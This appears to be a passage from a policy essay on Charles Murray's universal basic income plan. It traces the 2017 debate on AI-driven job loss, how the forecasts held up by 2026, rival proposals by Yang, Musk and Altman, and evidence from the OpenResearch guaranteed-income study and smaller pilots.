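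On 22 March 2017 he and Jared Bernstein debated Murray and Stern in New York on the motion that "the universal basic income is the safety net of the future". Murray says in the Intelligence Squared U.S. transcript that AI had long been oversold but had now reached the steep part of its curve. He expected the "really great hollowing out" in white-collar jobs such as accountancy and paralegal work, where he thought software already often made better judgments than employees.

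Furman replied by citing a study of lawyers, probably by McKinsey, which found that AI was replacing about 2 percent of their work each year. He said AI could not appear in court, negotiate or talk to clients, as lawyers do. He noted that 2 percent was about the average rate of productivity growth over the previous 60 years, so that pace was not new to the economy. Murray objected that he had said paralegals, not lawyers. He might also have pointed out that, at 2 percent a year, AI would replace a third of the original work after 20 years.

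A moment later Murray asked, "How many of us use travel agents now?" Furman said, "The unemployment rate is still below 5 percent." Both had a point, because an occupation can shrink quickly while the people who leave it, or who would once have joined it, find other work. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job, and Furman treats their withdrawal from the workforce as a serious problem in his 2019 chapter. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work fell from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent in 2016, mostly because of men with no more than a high school education, whose relative wages had also fallen. He warned that the "short run", in which displaced workers fail to find new jobs, could last for decades. He worried that AI would be like earlier automation, which had already gone badly for many people, so his written position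 is closer to Murray's than it sounded on stage.

Bernstein said he had seen plenty of people at work on his walk to the hall from Penn Station, and he listed jobs that still needed doing in infrastructure, teaching, child care and elder care. Murray had also named child care and elder care the summer before, and both men agreed that people would still want human carers. But Bernstein thought care work could supply good jobs and wanted the government to guarantee work at a living wage, while Murray thought many displaced men would not get care jobs.

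Stern argued more cautiously than his figures suggested, saying that it would be a mistake not to plan for possible mass job loss and that economists could not rule it out with past data. An audience member asked the other side whether they would support a basic income if automation brought unemployment to depression levels in 25 years. Furman joked that he would then let the robots design it. He was more concerned with preparing people for jobs over the next couple of decades. In writing, he argued that training and job-search help were a more direct response to AI than a basic income. He also argued that replacing existing programs with a universal grant would increase inequality, because those programs go mainly to the poorer half of the population.

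Murray supported Stern's plan that evening instead of defending his own. "We're going with Andy's plan, both of us are," he said. This was a considerable change because it set aside his own replacement condition. Stern also told the audience that the payment could be "a supplement" to work and did not have to take its place. Nobody asked Murray why he could now support such a plan, and he spent most of his time on the social case.

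Bernstein thought the partnership itself was dangerous. He argued that a basic income could pass only with significant conservative support, and that conservatives would support only a version that increased poverty by closing programs for the poor to pay for the grant. He credited this argument to Bob Greenstein, a poverty expert and colleague at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Murray's published plan was a good example of such a version, though he had set it aside for the night. When someone in the audience asked whether a basic income might be a Trojan horse for cutting the safety net, Stern said he would accept it only as a single package, with no repeal before the replacement. That condition is sensible, but it would not stop a later Congress from letting the payment lose value.

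Stern also argued that programs for everyone are politically safer than programs for the poor. Furman disagreed. He said that since the early 1970s Congress had cut Social Security benefits twice and never raised them. Over the same period, it had expanded the earned income tax credit eight times and never cut it, even though the credit goes only to low earners.

The audience voted before and after the debate:

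| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| For the motion | 35% | 31% |
| Against | 20% | 61% |
| Undecided | 45% | 8% |

Furman and Bernstein won easily. The vote covered the whole case, including the cost and the effect on poor families, so it does not show how many people rejected the forecast about AI. A listener could have accepted the forecast and still voted against the motion because the plan seemed unaffordable.

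### The forecasts ten years later

Murray's most clearly dated forecast, that self-driving vehicles would take four million people's driving jobs within ten years, was wrong. The ten years ended in August 2026 without losses on that scale. His number was a reasonable estimate of how many people were exposed. The Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017) also put threatened driving jobs at over four million. His timing was even cautious by industry standards, since the most optimistic companies in that report expected fully autonomous vehicles in regular use within three to five years. But in January 2024, NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption*, a digest of research on truckers, still described the replacement of human drivers as something that might happen "in the next few decades".

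The same research suggests that jobs may disappear differently from the way Murray imagined. When motor trucks began to replace horse-drawn wagons in the early twentieth century, young people avoided driving horses for a living, wages in the trade rose because newcomers wanted extra pay to enter a dying occupation, and the workforce grew older as it shrank. If trucking follows this pattern, many of the jobs will disappear as drivers retire and nobody replaces them, and a count of layoffs would not include most of those losses.

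His forecast for office work is harder to judge, because he gave it 10 to 15 years, a period that ends between 2026 and 2031. He has been more accurate than his opponents about the technology. AI can now do much of the research, drafting and routine analysis he had in mind when he spoke of paralegals and accountants. But this doesn't show that his forecast was right, because he was predicting how many people would still have jobs.

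Murray's favorite example, travel agents, gives a reason to expect a delay between technology taking over work and the jobs disappearing. Online booking replaced the main service that travel agents sold, and customers could switch at no cost. Even so, if the number of agents fell by a little over a third between 2000 and 2016, as Murray believed, the occupation was shrinking by about 2.5 or 3 percent a year. That is not much faster than the 2 percent a year that Furman quoted for lawyers' work and considered normal.

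## What later debates about AI and unemployment took from Murray

Murray's fear for office jobs became much more common after 2016. In February 2026 Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had centered a presidential campaign on basic income, predicted on Instagram that "millions of white-collar workers" would lose their jobs to AI within 12 to 18 months (Fore, 2026). Writers on AI and unemployment still cite Murray, but none of the best-known proposals copies the design of his grant, and no American government has adopted it.

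### Who cites Murray, and for what

Later academic work also paired Murray with Stern. *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (Hoynes and Rothstein, 2019) cited both men to show the range of people who supported a basic income. Hoynes and Rothstein also searched the New York Times for the phrase "universal basic income" and found no uses before 2014 and 30 in 2017. Murray was one of several authors who benefited from this interest and added to it. Hoynes and Rothstein counted six recent trade books in favor of some kind of basic income.

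Economists cited Murray's 2016 edition, in which he had put AI first, but did not treat it as his main argument. Kearney and Mogstad, in their Economic Strategy Group paper, linked the fear of automation to technology figures and the journalist Annie Lowrey. They named Murray as a prominent supporter who wanted to simplify a complicated welfare system. Hoynes and Rothstein classified him in the same way and explained why the difference matters. Reformers who think welfare traps people want them to work more, while those who expect jobs to disappear have less reason to care whether a basic income discourages work, and may even hope that it does. Murray's plan fits the argument about welfare traps because he had designed its phase-out to draw people into jobs.

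By 2026, Yang had replaced Stern in the pairing with Murray. Blaze Media's *Universal basic income is a dangerous delusion*, a conservative column, described basic income's supporters as "a strange coalition" of progressives like Yang and libertarians like Murray. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, also conservative, instead cited Murray against basic income. It argued that a basic income funded by AI would create the idle class it was supposed to prevent, and cited *Losing Ground* on how welfare can trap people in poverty. It didn't mention *In Our Hands*, so a reader who knew Murray only from this article would think he opposed basic income.

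Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, took the grant itself more seriously. In May 2026, he responded to Elon Musk's call for a "universal high income" with *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea*. Richards (2026) wrote that among the free-market versions, "Murray's plan may be the best." He still rejected it because he expected Washington to "stack a UBI atop existing programs". Murray had warned against this in 2016 and insisted that the grant replace those programs, but Richards thought politicians would never meet that condition.

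Richards and Murray also disagreed about how a guaranteed income would affect people's behavior. Richards argued that another $10,000 would make idleness more tempting for someone struggling with addiction. Murray thought family and neighbors would make such a person change. Richards, too, wants families, churches and civic organizations to support people when markets shift, but he expects a guaranteed check to weaken the habits that Murray hoped it would revive.

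No statement by Murray himself on AI and basic income since 2023 has come to light.

### Would the plan cost less than current spending?

Richards states that Murray's plan "would cost less than what we spend now" but shows no calculation. Hoynes and Rothstein had earlier estimated that the main income and health programs cost about $2.3 trillion a year and that paying $12,000 to every adult would cost about $3 trillion. In a footnote, they say their estimates do not support Murray's claim that replacing all existing transfers would be roughly cost-neutral.

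According to the same footnote, however, their $3 trillion figure ignores Murray's age limit and phase-out, so it is not the cost of his grant. He would also end many programs they did not count, including federal student loans, public hospitals, and child care and adoption programs. Murray's total of just over $2.5 trillion is about $200 billion above their figure for existing programs, and these extra cuts might cover much of the gap.

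Whether Richards is right for 2026 depends on whether the grant keeps up with inflation. He quotes the 2016 amount of $13,000, but consumer prices have risen by more than a third since then. At $13,000 he is probably right, because spending on pensions and health care has grown a great deal. Matching the grant's 2016 purchasing power would take more than $17,000, and the two totals would then be much closer.

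Any saving would come largely from older people. Hoynes and Rothstein calculated that the average household with a member over 65 received $17,400 in Social Security and another $12,900 in health benefits. They estimated that if a basic income replaced both, the average older person would lose more than a third of this support, even if insurers sold policies at close to cost.

A basic income would enormously increase spending and the deficit even if it replaced means-tested welfare, according to an article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. This seems to contradict Richards, but means-tested programs are the smaller part of what Murray wanted to close. Hoynes and Rothstein found that if the government kept Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, abolishing all the other programs on their list would pay for only about a fifth of a full basic income.

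### What Yang, Musk and Altman propose instead

Yang's Freedom Dividend would pay everyone aged 18 or over $1,000 a month. Kearney and Mogstad report that he would fund it by consolidating some welfare programs and introducing a value-added tax. People who already received benefits could choose between those benefits and the cash. A parent with $1,400 a month in benefits could keep them but would gain nothing, while someone with $300 a month in food assistance could switch and gain $700. Murray would have closed both people's programs. Yang's plan is much closer to Stern's than to Murray's in its amount, its starting age and the choice it offers.

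Musk has given far less detail. In February, Fortune (2026) noted that he had said little about how his universal income would work. On 17 April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" through federal checks, which he described as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He argued that the payments would not cause inflation because AI and robots would produce goods and services much faster than the money supply grew. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) accepted that AI would push prices down but denied that this made a universal income wise.

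According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), Musk also expects poverty to disappear, so that there will be "no need to save money". Murray's plan depended on people saving, because they would no longer have Social Security in old age.

Altman has moved away from the position he took in 2016. Knight reports that Altman said in a May 2026 interview with The Atlantic that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. He now favors "universal basic compute", a share for everyone in the computing power behind AI, or public wealth funds that would give citizens a stake in what AI earns. Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* likewise describes a shift to "collective ownership". The value of such a stake would depend on how well the AI industry does, while Murray proposed a fixed sum paid from the existing budget.

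Others would raise new money for cash payments. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. In April 2026 Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator running for Congress in New York, described an "AI Dividend" to Semafor. Government shareholdings in leading AI companies and a tax on AI use would fund it, and payments would start automatically when the economy met certain conditions. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, which had hosted Murray and Stern ten years earlier, replied that it was premature to debate an unaffordable program for a crisis that had not yet happened.

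| Proposal | Payment | Source of the money | Existing benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray, 2016 | $13,000 a year, falling to $6,500 for higher earners | Closing existing programs | Abolished |
| Yang, 2019 | $12,000 a year | Value-added tax and some welfare savings | Recipients choose between benefits and cash |
| Musk, 2026 | Federal checks, no amount given | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| Altman, 2026 | Share of computing power or of a public fund | AI-driven wealth | Not mentioned |
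| Bores, 2026 | Direct payments after an economic trigger | Tax on AI use and public shareholdings | Not mentioned |

Musk, Altman and Bores do not mention existing benefits in their proposals, so the natural reading is that their payments would be added to those benefits. Yang's plan would also be an addition for anyone who receives no benefits now. All four men share Murray's expectation that AI will take jobs, but none of them has adopted his condition that a basic income replace existing benefits.

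### The OpenResearch study

OpenResearch, a nonprofit, eventually ran the large experiment that Y Combinator had planned in 2016, with funding from Altman. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that two nonprofits gave 1,000 randomly selected participants $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 participants formed a comparison group and received $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in and around Dallas and Chicago and nearby rural counties. Their average household income had been about $29,900, so the $1,000 payments raised it by 40 percent.

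In the January 2026 revision of the paper, people who received the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients' labor market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower, and their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. For every dollar paid out, household income from other sources fell by about 28 cents.

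Altman had wondered in 2016 whether people would use their freedom to make new things. Recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure. They showed more interest in starting a business, but the researchers found no significant increase in the number who did. They also found no significant effect on degrees and no improvement in the quality of jobs. The researchers call the overall effect on work moderate.

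The results for health were also disappointing. The Editors' *How "Effective" Is Guaranteed Income?* quotes a companion paper that found no effect on physical health and could rule out even very small improvements. Recipients' mental health improved at first, but by the second year it was no better than the comparison group's.

Vivalt and colleagues also found no significant net change in marriage or divorce. This does not support Murray's hope that cash would encourage marriage, but recipients also did not show the increase in separations that he had reported from the 1970s experiments. However, Murray expected couples to marry because each partner would bring a grant, and the researchers did not set out to pay both partners.

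### Why an add-on cannot test Murray's plan

The organizers tried to keep participants from losing their existing benefits. They excluded people on federal disability insurance, households receiving Supplemental Security Income and residents of subsidized housing. Illinois passed a law to protect participants' food stamps, cash welfare, child care assistance, Medicaid and energy assistance. In Texas the protection covered only Medicaid and energy assistance. Because of these precautions, the researchers could measure what extra cash does for poor people, but not what happens when the government replaces benefits with cash.

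For some people the difference is small. Hoynes and Rothstein found that working-age households without children or disabled members received only about $500 a year per person in transfers, not counting health insurance. Most of Murray's grant would be new money to them, so the study is a reasonable guide to how they might respond. It is a poor guide for the single parent in Hemel's example, who would lose more in benefits than the grant paid in cash and might have to work more.

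The health results have the same limit, because nobody in the study had to give up Medicaid in return for the money. The study also could not test Murray's civic argument, which assumes that everyone has a grant and that no government agency will step in. Its recipients were few and spread across nineteen counties, and government agencies could still help them.

Smaller trials do not provide the missing evidence. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty were randomized trials with published results on employment. On average, the share of recipients with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four trials with at least 500 recipients, it fell by an average of 3.2 points. The large trials deserve more weight because half of the 30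 had 151 or fewer recipients, and the trials lost an average of 37 percent of participants before the end.

Supporters read the evidence differently. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from an organization that has funded such pilots, reviewed more than 40 of them and concluded that cash strengthens employment. One of its main findings is that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programs. This count gives a trial with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000. Corinth and Mayhew warn that even the best pilots may not predict the effects of a permanent national program. Landry (2024), who supports guaranteed income, objects to the common comparison of pilots with drug trials for similar reasons.

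These pilots were nevertheless the main way basic income entered American policy after 2016, and they had no visible connection to Murray's design. They paid selected groups, usually poor, for a limited time, and did not close the welfare system to fund the payments. Smith (2026), in *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, credits the early trial in Stockton, California, with starting the movement and reports that Republicans then tried to ban such programs. Supporters of basic income had often cited Murray as proof that the idea appealed to the right, but his support did not win over these politicians. In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood said in early 2026 that the government was considering a basic income for workers in industries threatened by AI. Fortune's account of his remarks describes support for displaced workers, whereas Murray's plan was meant to replace the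 welfare state.

### Opposition from Murray's own institute

AEI takes no official position on policy, and several of its scholars have argued against basic income. Pethokoukis (2024), in *UBI Needs AGI to Make Sense*, admired the simplicity of replacing the whole welfare system with one payment. He thought such a large change would need strong evidence of a benefit, and he did not find it in the OpenResearch results. His caution is fair, but the study could not have supplied that evidence because it left the welfare system in place.

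Pethokoukis also quoted his colleague Michael Strain, who shared Cochrane's doubt that a single payment would last and expected politicians to start by adding help for blind people and injured workers. Murray had proposed a constitutional amendment to prevent this. Pethokoukis mentioned neither the amendment nor Murray, although AEI had published Murray's plan.

Kevin Corinth, another AEI economist, focused on proposals to add a basic income to existing benefits. Pethokoukis quotes him as saying that $12,000 for every adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year and that a permanent program would probably reduce work more than the short trials had. He preferred temporary help, wider work requirements and smaller marriage penalties. After the Democrats won Congress in November 2026, Corinth and Joshua Bandoch urged them to reject basic income in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation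 and Reduce Employment* (2026), and warned of an emerging alliance between Democrats and large technology companies. In 2016, journalists had described a similar alliance, with Murray as its conservative member.

### Other remedies for job loss

Pethokoukis thought a basic income might make sense only if machines matched or exceeded people in both mental and physical work, which is what he meant by artificial general intelligence (AGI). If AI took many jobs but left plenty for people to do, he would subsidize earnings, even if some workers received most of their income from the government. Kearney and Mogstad also prefer wage subsidies, because the earned income tax credit has drawn people, especially single women, into work, while unconditional cash tends to reduce work.

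Wage insurance more directly targets people whose skills lose value. When a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, it pays part of the difference, usually for a limited period. If it covered half the loss, an accountant whose salary fell from $80,000 to $50,000 would receive $15,000 a year. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor discussed the idea with the comedian Jon Stewart in April 2026, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026).

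Matt Bruenig, whom Brookings listed among the left-wing supporters of basic income in 2016, now makes the case for familiar programs. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), he argues that rich countries already know how to support people without jobs and that more productive technology makes this easier. His editor gives unemployment benefits, free education and guaranteed health care as examples. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards worries about AI partly because the American safety net is weak, according to Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*. Both views point toward strengthening the kind of programs Murray wanted to abolish.

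The best remedy depends on how many jobs are left. Wage insurance and wage subsidies help only people who find work, and American unemployment benefits usually run out within about six months. If AI left millions of people without work for years, they would need another lasting source of income. Bores would begin payments when there were clear signs of such a change, and Amodei would consider long-term support if the loss of work proved large and permanent. Murray would have abolished unemployment insurance at the start, before anyone knew whether the jobs would come back.
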